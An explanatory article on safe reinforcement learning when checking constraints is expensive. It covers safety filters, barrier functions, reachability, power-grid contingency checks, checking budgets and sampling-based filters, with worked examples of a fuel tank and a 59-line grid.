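# Safe reinforcement learning when checking constraints is costly

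## Safe reinforcement learning and what makes a safety check expensive

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning is for systems with limits that the controller must respect even while it learns, such as a maximum pressure, a voltage band or a distance from other vehicles. Many of its methods assume there is a test for whether an action would break a limit. That test is a single comparison in a toy problem, but in a power grid or a chemical plant it can take a long simulation, an optimisation, a proof, a laboratory analysis or hours of an engineer's time. A controller that acts every second, and may need millions of practice steps before it performs well, cannot wait for a test like that before each action.

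### A controller that fills a tank

An imaginary controller fills a fuel tank from a pipeline. Once a minute it reads the *state*, here the tank level and the rate of inflow, and chooses an *action*, here how much to raise or lower the inflow over the next minute. After each action it receives a *reward*, which the engineers might define as the volume delivered in that minute minus a small penalty for valve wear. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action.

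Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The training program runs it through many fills, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The engineers don't specify how to fill a tank, and nothing in the procedure keeps the fuel inside it unless they add a safeguard.

The usual approach is to measure fuel delivered and fuel spilled separately. Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward each time fuel overflows, but the size of the penalty would determine how much extra fuel delivered makes up for a given spill, and it is hard to know in advance what size produces acceptable behaviour.

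### Limits on average and limits at every step

A *constrained Markov decision process* does this formally. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function r, a cost function c that measures how unsafe a step is, and a budget d. The task is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

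where E is the average over everything random in a run, the sums go over the time steps t, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that gives later steps less weight. Cost and reward have the same mathematical shape here, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity: an algorithm can fold the cost into the reward with an adjustable multiplier.

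The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expectation, E. Let the cost be 1 for a fill that ends in an overflow and 0 otherwise, ignore discounting, and set d to 0.01. A policy that overflows one fill in every hundred satisfies the constraint exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an expected-cost constraint guarantees nothing about any single run. It adds that computing the true expectation would take infinitely many runs, so experimenters can only estimate it from a finite number.

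Many physical limits are stricter than this. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A limit on the average would still allow the robot to drop some glasses. A step-wise constraint instead requires c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w at every step t of every run, for some fixed limit w.

One common intermediate form limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step. If each unsafe step counts as 1, limiting the average also limits this probability, because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them. An undiscounted limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run therefore keeps the chance of any violation at or below 1%. The bound can be very loose, because a run with fifty unsafe steps adds fifty to the count of unsafe steps but only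 one to the count of unsafe runs.

The choice between limiting the average and limiting every step affects how much work checking takes. Engineers can test a limit on the average by running the policy many times and looking at the totals. To enforce a limit at every step, they have to judge each action before it takes effect, which depends on much more than the current state.

### Within the limit and already lost

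Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how a failed level sensor at the Buncefield oil depot in Britain kept the high-level alarm from sounding. An independent switch then failed to shut off the inflow, and the tank overflowed, which led to an explosion. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance on preventing such accidents, gives the example of a tank 20 m high that receives up to 1,200 m³ of product an hour. Stopping the flow takes two minutes, during which 40 m³ can arrive and raise the level by 8 cm, so the automatic shut-off has to act at 19.92 m.

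That figure allows for full flow until the last second. Suppose instead that the valve closes evenly, so that the inflow falls in a straight line from full rate to zero over the two minutes. Half as much product arrives and the level rises by 4 cm. A smaller inflow also takes less time to stop, so the rise shrinks with the square of the flow. If the valve starts to close at level h (in metres) and inflow q (in m³ per hour), the level comes to rest at

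h + 0.04 × (q / 1,200)²

If a tank with a 20 m limit is filled to 19.97 m and the inflow is at full rate, the level will reach at least 20.01 m whatever the controller does. At half the inflow, the controller can still stop the level at 19.98 m. A check that only compares the current level with 20 m passes both states, even though overflow is unavoidable in the first.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) derive a formula of the same type for a car heading towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

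The *safe set* is the set of states from which some sequence of actions can keep the constraints satisfied from then on. For the idealised tank, it contains every pair of level and inflow for which the expression above is at most 20. From any state in the set, at least one action keeps the system in the set, a property control theorists call control invariance. The set depends on the equipment as well as the limit, so a faster valve would enlarge it. Few systems have a formula this short. Hobbs and colleagues point out that when the system is complex, methods that describe the safe set explicitly tend to recover only part of it, sometimes a small part. A controller confined to that part is safe, but it must avoid some harmless actions.

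### The safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the plant. It passes a proposed action that keeps the system in the safe set and alters one that does not, by as little as possible. In symbols, with a′ for the proposed action and f(s, a) for the state that a model predicts after action a in state s, the filter solves

minimise ‖a − a′‖² over the available actions a, subject to f(s, a) lying in the safe set

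Suppose the tank is at 19.94 m with full inflow, and the policy proposes another minute at full rate. The level would reach 19.98 m, and closing the valve from there would add 4 cm, for a final level of 20.02 m. The nearest acceptable action reduces the inflow steadily over the minute to about 937 m³ an hour, after which an immediate shutdown would bring the level to rest at exactly 20 m. A real filter would keep some margin for errors in the model. Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one is called a *projection*.

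The filter does not depend on how the proposed action was chosen. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter does the same job for a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student lost consciousness in a 9g turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The filter's independence is a large advantage in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes constantly during training, because nobody has to verify the policy again after each change.

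The hard part is determining what lies in the safe set. The three main approaches in the literature differ in where this work is done.

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new safe continuation at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as an optimisation over a sequence of future actions. The sequence must keep the system within the limits at every step and end in a terminal set, a region where a simple trusted controller can hold the system indefinitely. For the tank, any level below 20 m with the valve shut will do. The solver picks the qualifying sequence whose first action is closest to the proposed one. The filter applies that action and repeats the search at the next step. If the solver fails to find a new full-length plan, the system can follow the rest of the previous plan to the terminal set,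 where the trusted controller can hold it, so a plan of, say, twenty steps supports a guarantee with no time limit.

This argument assumes a perfect model. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits tighter for later steps of the plan. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability, provided the model error is small enough. A related check that takes less computation simulates one fixed backup manoeuvre, such as "shut the valve now", and accepts an action if the manoeuvre works from the state that action leads to. This check rejects some actions after which a different manoeuvre would have worked.

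A *control barrier function* replaces the plan with a single number. It is a function b of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside. For the tank, 20 − h − 0.04 × (q / 1,200)² works. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) took barrier functions, which until then served to verify that a system stays inside a set, and turned them into a tool for designing controllers that keep it there. In discrete time a common form of the rule is

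b(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × b(current state)

for some η between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most the fraction η in one step, so it can never fall below zero. The filter only has to look one step ahead. Someone has to find b first, however, and for nonlinear systems that is generally hard.

*Reachability analysis* computes the safe set itself. The most common version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, starts from the states that violate the constraint and works backwards in time to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. The remaining states form the largest safe set the model allows. Standard solvers do this on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the two-variable tank needs 10,000 points and a six-variable system needs a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes direct application as intractable in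 most cases for this reason. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a practical limit of roughly five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that comparisons must separate building the certificate from using it. Reachability analysis takes a great deal of computation to prepare but little to use afterwards. A barrier function also takes little computation to use, and less to prepare than reachability if someone can find one, but it usually covers a smaller set. A predictive filter needs only a small terminal set in advance and does most of its computation while the plant is running.

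### Where the cost comes from

"Expensive" can mean several different things here, and a remedy for one kind of expense may do nothing for another.

The most obvious burden is the computing time each check takes. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the computing load of predictive filters as substantial and unpredictable. The unpredictability may well be the worse problem, because a controller has a deadline at every step and the solver must always meet it. During training, the time adds up. With one 50-millisecond check per step, ten million steps would need almost six days of checking. Some methods also check more than one action per step. Zhao and colleagues describe a scheme that keeps drawing new actions from the policy until one passes.

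Other work has to be done before the first check. Yin and colleagues note that constructing a valid barrier function takes significant manual effort and restrictive assumptions. Industrial safety analysis also requires preparation, though it is less mathematical. Akintoye and Harrow estimate how long a plant has between an alarm and a hazardous event, first by dividing the distance from the alarm setting to the danger point by the rate of change, and then with a dynamic simulation, because real equipment responds nonlinearly. For one distillation column in a para-xylene plant, the simulation required modelling the surrounding equipment down to the pipelines and shutdown valves, and simulating each hazard scenario separately. Some of this work has to be repeated when the plant changes. Hobbs and colleagues count this in favour of methods that simulate a recovery on the spot, because those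 methods only need new parameters, while a safe set computed in advance has to be recomputed.

Some constraints can't be checked by computation alone. Checking a limit on a product's composition may require a sample and a laboratory analysis, and the result can arrive long after the controller has acted. Models also depend on measurement, and Schoellig and colleagues observe that purely data-driven ones may need more data than is practical to collect on a real system.

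People are slow and scarce, and they make mistakes. Akintoye and Harrow cite a recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm, but operators had far less time in the three scenarios whose simulations they report. The British fuel-storage guidance doesn't let analysts assume a failure rate below one in ten for an ordinary alarm and its operator combined. But human judgement is the only full check available for some constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where nobody has written the constraint down, and the algorithm has to infer both the cost function and its threshold from people's preferences.

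The most awkward checks carry the risk they are meant to measure. Without an adequate model, trying an action may be the only way to learn whether it is safe. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods designed to ensure safety only after training from methods designed to ensure it throughout, which require either a lot of prior knowledge or very cautious exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes this caution explicit with an algorithm that tracks the cost incurred so far in a run and a pessimistic estimate of what a known conservative policy would add. The algorithm switches to that policy when necessary to stay within the budget. It tries riskier behaviour only in simulated runs, or *rollouts*, of a learned model.

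The *full check* is the most trustworthy test available for an action, whatever form it takes. There are three broad ways to avoid running it at every step. Sampling methods test a limited number of rollouts or candidate actions, so their results are statistical. Amortised methods do the heavy work in advance, either by training a model to stand in for the check (a *learned filter*) or by deriving the permitted actions from a model of the system and a formal statement of the constraint (a *shield*). Selective methods run the full check only on actions that a test needing fewer resources leaves in doubt.

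## Stating the constraint and budgeting for checks

How much checking a controller needs depends on how its designers word the constraint. If they require a small power grid to survive the loss of any two lines, not just one, the number of simulations per action can grow thirtyfold. Designers therefore need to settle the wording before they budget for checks.

### What the constraint has to specify

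The example for both is a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to towns. In *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on a simulated grid with 36 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect) and 59 lines, counting transformers. Every five minutes the controller can disconnect a line, reconnect one or do nothing. Disconnecting a line redistributes power over the remaining lines, which sometimes relieves an overloaded one.

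Designers first state which constraints must hold. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists the operator's duties as keeping lines below the load at which they overheat, keeping voltages in a safe range, and balancing generation against consumption. The example here uses only the line limits. How strict a limit is also matters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates hard limits, such as equipment ratings, from soft ones, such as electric-car owners' satisfaction with their charging. A soft limit rarely justifies a resource-intensive check before every action.

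The permitted probability of a violation means little unless it is stated with the horizon it covers. A simulated month in Dwivedi and colleagues' tests has 8,062 five-minute steps. If every step carried an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in the month would be 55%. To hold the monthly figure to 1%, the chance per step has to be about 1 in 800,000, which is too low to confirm by observing a few thousand steps.

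Next come the disturbances the system has to withstand. If the rule covers the simultaneous loss of any k lines out of L, the number of cases is

L! / (k! × (L − k)!)

A network with 59 lines has 59 possible single-line losses, 1,711 pairs and 32,509 triples. Giraud, Rajaei and Cremer (2024), in *Constraint-driven deep learning for N-k security constrained optimal power flow*, try a rule that weights each case by its probability and treats failures of nearby lines as more strongly correlated, as in a storm. The rule can give a likely pair more weight than an unlikely single loss, but it requires estimates of the probabilities.

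The designers must also decide whether the constraint applies during training. It must if the controller learns on the real system, which Su and colleagues find mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Grid controllers usually learn in simulators, where an overload does no damage. Running the filter in the simulator is optional and adds computing time, but it may be worthwhile because the policy then learns with the corrections the filter will make in operation.

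Finally, the system needs a fallback controller for when no proposed action passes the check, and that fallback needs testing like any other controller. For the fuel tank, the fallback was to shut the valve. On a power grid, doing nothing is not a reliably safe fallback. In Dwivedi and colleagues' tests, a controller that never acted kept the 36-bus grid running for an average of only 4,734 of the 8,062 steps. On a 118-bus grid, a controller that only reconnected lines lasted 2,814 steps, against 4,372 for one that never acted.

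### The rule on the loss of one element

Grid operators follow the *N−1 criterion*, under which the failure of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, must leave the remaining elements able to operate within their limits. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires operators to test their grids against a list of such failures, called contingencies, at least once every 15 minutes.

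A grid can fail this test while every line is below its limit. The regulation classes that as an alert state, and classes it as an emergency if a limit is already broken. Unlike the tank at 19.97 m, which was certain to overflow, a grid in the alert state exceeds a limit only if a critical element fails.

Under the rule, the grid still counts as normal if the operator could bring it back within its limits after the failure with a remedial action, such as switching another line or changing a power station's output. Those limits may allow brief overloads, which give the operator time to act. A faithful check could take much more computation, because it would have to search for a remedy whenever an outage caused a violation. The 36-bus grid offers 119 switching actions (59 disconnections, 59 reconnections and doing nothing), so in the worst case checking one candidate action would take 59 ×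 119 = 7,021 simulations. The example uses a stricter and simpler version of the rule, in which no line may exceed its limit after the loss of any single line, before any remedy is applied. This version will block some actions that the regulation would permit.

The N−1 criterion doesn't require the grid to survive a second failure immediately after the first. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, the operator then has to restore compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable". Research benchmarks are often laxer. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that the basic rules of the best-known competition for grid controllers don't account for failures, although some editions added an opponent that attacks lines. A good score under the basic rules is therefore weak evidence that a controller meets the criterion.

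### Adding up the cost

To check one candidate action, a program applies it to a model of the grid, removes one line and runs a *power flow*, which calculates the voltages and line loadings for given generation and consumption. The program compares the loadings with their limits, then restores the line and repeats with the next. A grid with 59 lines needs 59 power flows, not counting one for the intact grid. If each took 10 milliseconds, checking one candidate would take 0.59 seconds.

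The total cost of checking over the life of a controller is

total = P + T₁ × k₁ × c₁ + T₂ × k₂ × c₂

P is the amount of a resource used in preparation, such as building the model. T is the number of steps, k is the number of checks per step, and c is the amount of the resource each check uses. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for training and operation. The resource can be computing time, money, laboratory samples or an engineer's hours.

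For the grid, c is 0.59 seconds in both phases. A million training steps with one candidate per step take 590,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. But a filter that rejects an action has to find another, and it may test many. With twenty candidates per step, the same training takes 137 days. A year of operation has about 105,000 five-minute decisions, which at twenty candidates each take 14 days of computing, spread over the year. A single training run therefore takes as much computing as more than nine years of operation. Developers also usually train more than once. Dwivedi and colleagues, for example, trained separate networks for different penalties on switching.

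Each factor in the formula offers a way to save computing time. An algorithm that learns from fewer steps reduces T₁. Dwivedi and colleagues phased out most random exploration over 26,000 steps, and checking twenty candidates at each step would take three and a half days. Their controllers also intervene only when some line reaches 95% of its limit, and a filter that skipped the other steps would have a much lower k. Screening with a simpler model first reduces the average c. Training a learned filter moves computation into P. Labelling 100,000 example actions with the full check would take 16 hours.

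### The time limit on each decision

A controller can stay within its total budget for checks and still get the results too late. In operation, k₂ × c₂ must fit within the time available for one decision, where c₂ is now the duration of the slowest possible check.

Checks for the grid fit easily within the five-minute interval. Checking twenty candidates takes 11.8 seconds, and checking all 119 switching actions would take only 70 seconds. Training is the bottleneck here. But if a stronger rule required the grid to survive every single loss and every pair of losses, each candidate would need 1,770 power flows, and checking twenty candidates would take 354 seconds, 54 seconds longer than the interval.

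A robot that makes 100 decisions a second might have a safety check that takes 50 milliseconds, again an illustrative figure. With one check per step, a million training steps need about 14 hours of checking, which is tolerable because the simulation can pause during each check. The bottleneck is operation, because the real robot can't pause and has only 10 milliseconds per decision. By the time a check finishes, five decisions have come due.

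Skipping nine checks out of ten would cut the grid's 137 days to 14, but it would do little for the robot, because each remaining check would still take 50 milliseconds. The robot needs a faster check, or one that starts earlier and works from a prediction of the state.

### How long a power flow really takes

Ten milliseconds is high for a 36-bus grid. *Benchmarks (grid size)*, a page of timings for the open-source power-flow library lightsim2grid, lists the average time one laptop core needs per outage as 0.047 milliseconds on a grid of 118 buses, 1.06 on one of 1,354 and 9.35 on one of 9,241. Even at the 118-bus speed, the example's 137 days would fall to about 15 hours. A team with that library and a grid this small could probably just run the full check.

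The illustrative figure is realistic for a grid of continental size, but such a grid has far more than 59 lines. Artoisenet and Verstraete (2026), in *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment*, timed three solvers on a 9,241-bus model that resembles the European network and reported averages from 6.76 to 97.03 milliseconds per outage. The model has 13,797 lines, so checking one candidate action against the outage of each line would take 93 seconds at the fastest speed. Checking twenty candidates would take 31 minutes, which exceeds the time limit, and a million training steps with one candidate each would take three years. These estimates are optimistic because the tests left out the generators' limits on reactive power (the component of alternating-current power that supports voltage) and outages that split the grid in two.

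A check that covers more than line loadings takes even longer. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) describes a study of 57,122 single and double failures that also tested whether the grid would settle after a small disturbance. The study took about five hours on a computing cluster, but operators may need an answer within 15 minutes.

### What parallel hardware changes

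The power flows for the 59 outages and twenty candidates are independent, so with 1,180 processors and no overhead, all the power flows for one decision could run at once and finish in 10 milliseconds. The million training steps would then take under three hours instead of 137 days. They would still use about 3,300 processor-hours, the same as running the power flows one at a time.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of identical calculations at once, are a common way to get this parallelism. Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*, tested one on a 2,869-bus grid with 3,804 outages. Their fastest method took 0.155 milliseconds per outage, compared with 0.126 for a well-optimised program on 80 ordinary cores and 2.35 on a single core. The complete check therefore takes about nine seconds on one core and roughly half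 a second on either the GPU or the 80 cores. On the 118-bus grid, the single core was faster than the GPU.

The fastest GPU method also failed to reach a solution for about a tenth of the outages on the larger grid. A slower variant, at 0.342 milliseconds, solved about 99%. A filter can't treat an unsolved outage as safe, so it has to block the action or pass the case to a more robust solver. Linear approximations are far faster than either variant. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports over a million evaluations a second on grids of several thousand buses, with some loss of accuracy.

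Extra processors can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. A power flow solver improves its estimate in rounds, each starting from the previous result. The steps of a rollout must also run in order, because each state depends on the previous action, although a training program can run many rollouts in parallel. Physical checks are even less flexible. A second laboratory instrument doubles the number of samples per day, but each sample takes as long as before, and a single plant can try only one action at a time.

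### Questions that narrow the choice

With the constraint in words and the budget in numbers, designers can ask what would make a method unsuitable for their system.

- **Does the full check fit already?** If a better solver or more processors bring both the total and the slowest decision within budget, no substitute is necessary.
- **Which part of the budget breaks?** An excessive training total leaves room for methods that check less often. A missed deadline calls for a faster answer at the moment of decision.
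- **Can a computer perform the check?** A simulation can label a million examples overnight if each takes a few milliseconds. A laboratory or a panel of engineers may manage a few dozen.
- **Is there a model, and how wrong can it be?** A proof about a model covers the real plant only as far as the two agree.
- **How many missed violations are acceptable, and over what period?** A limit of one in a hundred runs is within reach of statistical testing. A limit of one in a million steps needs either a great deal of data or an argument that doesn't rest on counting failures.
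- **From which states does the fallback work?** A filter that can always hand over to a proven fallback can afford to reject actions it is unsure about. Without one, a false alarm may itself be dangerous.
- **How often does the system change?** A grid in which lines go out for maintenance every week may use up a prepared safe set or a trained filter before it has repaid its cost.

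## Checking by sampling

Sampling replaces an exhaustive check with a limited number of random trials. A program can draw candidate actions from the policy and test each one. It can also draw sequences of future actions to see whether a proposed action leaves any safe way to continue. If the exact behavior of the controlled system is unknown, the program can draw several plausible models of it and look for a policy that is safe in all of them. Testers also sample whole runs of a finished policy to estimate how often it fails, but this happens after training and doesn't protect any individual action.

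### Drawing actions until one is safe

Many reinforcement learning policies produce a probability distribution over actions, and the controller draws one action from it. In *rejection sampling*, the controller checks whether the drawn action is safe and draws again if it isn't. If each draw is safe with probability p, the average number of draws is 1/p.

Suppose a controller for the 59-line grid chooses the output of several power stations from a continuous range, and each check takes 0.59 seconds. If half the draws are safe, a decision takes 1.2 seconds on average. If one draw in a hundred is safe, the average is 59 seconds, and about one decision in 165 overruns the five-minute interval. If one in a thousand is safe, the average is nearly ten minutes. Safe actions can easily be this rare. If an action has ten components, each with an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, only one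 draw in 1,024 passes.

Rejection sampling has the advantage of preserving the relative probabilities that the policy assigns to safe actions. If one safe action was twice as likely as another, it still is. Projection, by contrast, can produce an action that the policy would almost never choose.

Rejection sampling tends to be slowest at the start of training, when the policy is close to random. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) treat each rejected action as a step in which the system stays where it was and the policy receives a penalty, so the policy learns to propose allowed actions. Hung et al. prove that the best policy for the original problem is still the best one under this scheme. Intuitively, proposing a forbidden action uses up a step and brings only a penalty.

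The tests covered simulated robots, a communications network and a bike-sharing scheme. After training, between 72% and 100% of the policy's draws were acceptable, depending on the task, so the worst case needed 1.4 draws on average. An older method that searches for allowed actions during training had a higher rate on several tasks, but it relied heavily on solving optimisation problems. The new method usually solved between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer of these problems than its competitors, though it still used projection during testing for the draws that failed.

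The constraints in these tests were one-line formulas. For a four-legged robot, for example, the sum of the squared joint torques could not exceed 2. Checking such a formula takes almost no time, and the slow part is finding the nearest allowed action. When the check itself is slow, the number of draws matters, because each draw needs a full check whether it is accepted or rejected. A higher acceptance rate would reduce the number of checks, though never below one per decision. If the rate rose from 5% to 80%, the grid controller would need 1.25 checks per step instead of 20, and a million training steps would take 8.5 days of checking instead of 137.

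### Redrawing near a safe action

*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) combines rejection with projection. Its policies learn from demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the same problem arises when a constraint, such as a new obstacle on a shelf, was absent from training. The method works with flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action (here a short sequence of robot movements) through a series of small changes. Because the action takes shape gradually, the program can restart the process partway through.

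The program first draws an action and finds the nearest safe one. If the distance δ between them is within a small tolerance, the robot executes the draw. Otherwise the program mixes the safe action with fresh noise,

restart point = n × (nearest safe action) + (1 − n) × noise, where n = k / (k + δ)

and runs the policy from there to get a new draw. The constant k sets how strongly the search stays near the projected action. A draw far outside the safe set leads to a lot of noise, which gives the policy a chance to choose a different route, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. A near miss leads to a small adjustment. As k approaches zero, the method becomes rejection sampling, and as k grows without limit, it becomes projection.

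In simulation, a robot arm had to take a cube from a shelf and put it on a table without touching obstacles that were new to the policy. Over 150 tasks, CS-Pi succeeded without a collision 81% of the time, projection 55% and gradient guidance 32%. Gradient guidance steers the policy away from obstacles while the policy is still generating the action. If the action could still go left or right of an obstacle, the steering relies on an average of the two routes, which may go through the obstacle. Rejection sampling succeeded 35% of the time and ran the policy's network 8,745 times per attempt, compared with 271 for CS-Pi.

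Projection failed mainly because it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles. Collisions occurred in 6% of its attempts and 3% of CS-Pi's. On a simpler two-dimensional navigation task, projection reached the goal safely in 99.8% of runs and CS-Pi in 99.0%, so CS-Pi's extra work isn't always worthwhile. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and gradient guidance in 5, though CS-Pi's lead over projection could easily be due to chance.

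Bhattacharya and colleagues do not prove that the loop finds a safe draw. If it hasn't found one after a fixed number of attempts, the program executes the projection of the last draw. On the real arm this happened for about 5% of the planned movements, and the projected movement typically still overlapped an obstacle by about a centimetre. The method also has to compute the nearest safe action on every pass. That is quick for boxes and joint limits, but if the only check is a long simulation that returns yes or no, finding the nearest safe action could take hundreds of checks.

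### Sampling what could happen next

The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger solves an optimisation problem at every step to find a safe continuation. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) replaces the solver with random trials. This is useful when the constraint function has jumps or corners, as with the distance to the nearest of several obstacles, because gradient-based solvers often perform poorly on such functions.

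The filter always holds a stored backup, a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe from its current state. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the policy's proposed action and uses a model to predict the next state.
2. From that state, it draws N sequences of future actions, each H steps long, and simulates them all.
3. If at least one sequence stays safe throughout, the filter passes the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as the new backup.
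4. If every sequence fails, the filter applies the first action of the old backup. It keeps the rest and adds an action at the end that holds the system in a safe state.

When the fuel level in the tank is 19.90 m with full inflow, another minute at full rate raises it to 19.94 m, and shutting the valve then stops it at 19.98 m. The filter allows the extra minute if one of the sampled sequences closes the valve fast enough. At 19.94 m, another minute at full rate would make an overflow unavoidable, so the filter follows its backup and starts to close the valve.

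Random sampling can miss a safe continuation even when one exists. If the valve must close fast at all four steps, and a random action has a one-in-ten chance of closing it fast enough, only one random sequence in 10,000 is safe. The filter therefore needs a better way to choose where to sample. Park and colleagues start with 12 trial sequences and adjust them over five rounds. Each round moves the sequences towards safer behaviour and pushes them apart so that they don't all follow the same route. The filter then draws its N samples from around these 12. The standard alternative, the cross-entropy method, fits a single bell curve, which tends to settle on one route. In a test with scattered obstacles, the robot got stuck with the cross-entropy filter but reached its goal with the new one.

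Filters that use optimisation can have the same difficulty. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) describes a simulation in which a wall blocked the way. A filter that followed only the policy's most likely plan stopped near the wall. A filter that handled each alternative plan separately also stopped there, even though it ran one optimisation per plan at every step.

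### How many sequences to draw

Park and colleagues set the number of sequences with the formula

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

If the filter overrides the policy, then with confidence 1 − β, a new sequence from the same distribution would be safe with probability at most ε. The paper uses ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. This makes ln(1/β) about 36.84, and 20 × 37.84 rounds up to 757 sequences.

The formula comes from the *scenario approach*, a method for making decisions under uncertain conditions. It samples possible conditions, finds the best decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them, and bounds the probability that this decision would violate the constraint under a new condition. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) calls this probability the decision's violation probability. For convex problems with d decision variables, *Margin theory for the scenario-based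 approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives a standard sample size of (2d + 2 ln(1/β))/ε. Setting d to 1 gives the filter's formula.

A direct argument gives a smaller number. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the possible sequences are safe. One draw then fails with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all fail with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep this at or below β, the filter needs

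N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For the same ε and β, this is 36.84 / 0.1054, or 350 sequences after rounding up. The filter needs more than twice as many simulations because it relies on the scenario theorem, which covers much more general problems.

At ten decisions a second, a β of 10⁻¹⁶ per decision amounts to one unlucky override in about 30 million years. The sample count depends much more on ε than on β. Relaxing β to 10⁻⁶ reduces the direct sample count only from 350 to 132, but tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it to 3,666.

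With 757 sequences and a horizon of 20 steps, the filter simulates 15,140 steps per decision, not counting the work of positioning the samples. If a simulator step takes a microsecond, these steps take 15 milliseconds. If each step were a full check of the 59-line grid at 0.59 seconds, they would take two and a half hours. At 0.047 milliseconds per outage, the fastest power-flow timing for a small grid, the same checks would take 42 seconds. Running the sequences in parallel would shorten these times.

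### Where the safety comes from

Drawing more sequences per step reduces needless overrides but does not make the system safer. If the filter drew only one, it would be just as safe but would override the policy far more often.

As with the predictive safety filter, the stored backup plan keeps the system safe. If the search finds no new safe plan, the system can follow the backup into the terminal set, no matter how thorough the search was.

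This argument requires an exact model with no randomness. The filter must also draw only sequences that end in the terminal set, and it must find a safe one at the first step, since it has no backup before then. For a robot, the terminal set can be the states in which it is stationary and clear of obstacles, so the horizon must be longer than the time it needs to stop. If the real robot brakes more slowly than the model predicts, the backup itself may lead to a collision, however many sequences the filter draws.

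*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two safety filters on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety problems. One filter simulated what would follow an action, and the other relied on a learned estimate. With the simulating filter, there were no violations during training, and the final reward was at least as high as without a filter. With the learned estimate, there were far fewer violations than with the unfiltered methods, but some remained.

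### How often the filter intervenes

Park and colleagues measured overrides by placing a simulated robot at every point of a fine grid among obstacles, always at full speed and facing the same way. They counted the positions at which the filter rejected the proposed action, then drew 100,000 more sequences from each of those positions to see how many were safe.

| ε | Sequences drawn | Overrides, new method | Overrides, cross-entropy | Largest share of safe sequences after an override, new method |
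|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% |

Drawing twenty times as many sequences reduced the overrides by less than 4%, while changing where the filter drew them reduced the overrides by 19% without drawing more. The share of safe sequences stayed far below ε, so the formula overestimates the number of samples needed for this robot.

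The theorem also holds for the cross-entropy filter, which overrode more often and left the robot stuck in the earlier test. This is because ε refers only to the distribution from which the filter draws. A filter that draws from a poorly chosen distribution can satisfy the theorem and still block many actions that have a safe continuation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is therefore not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

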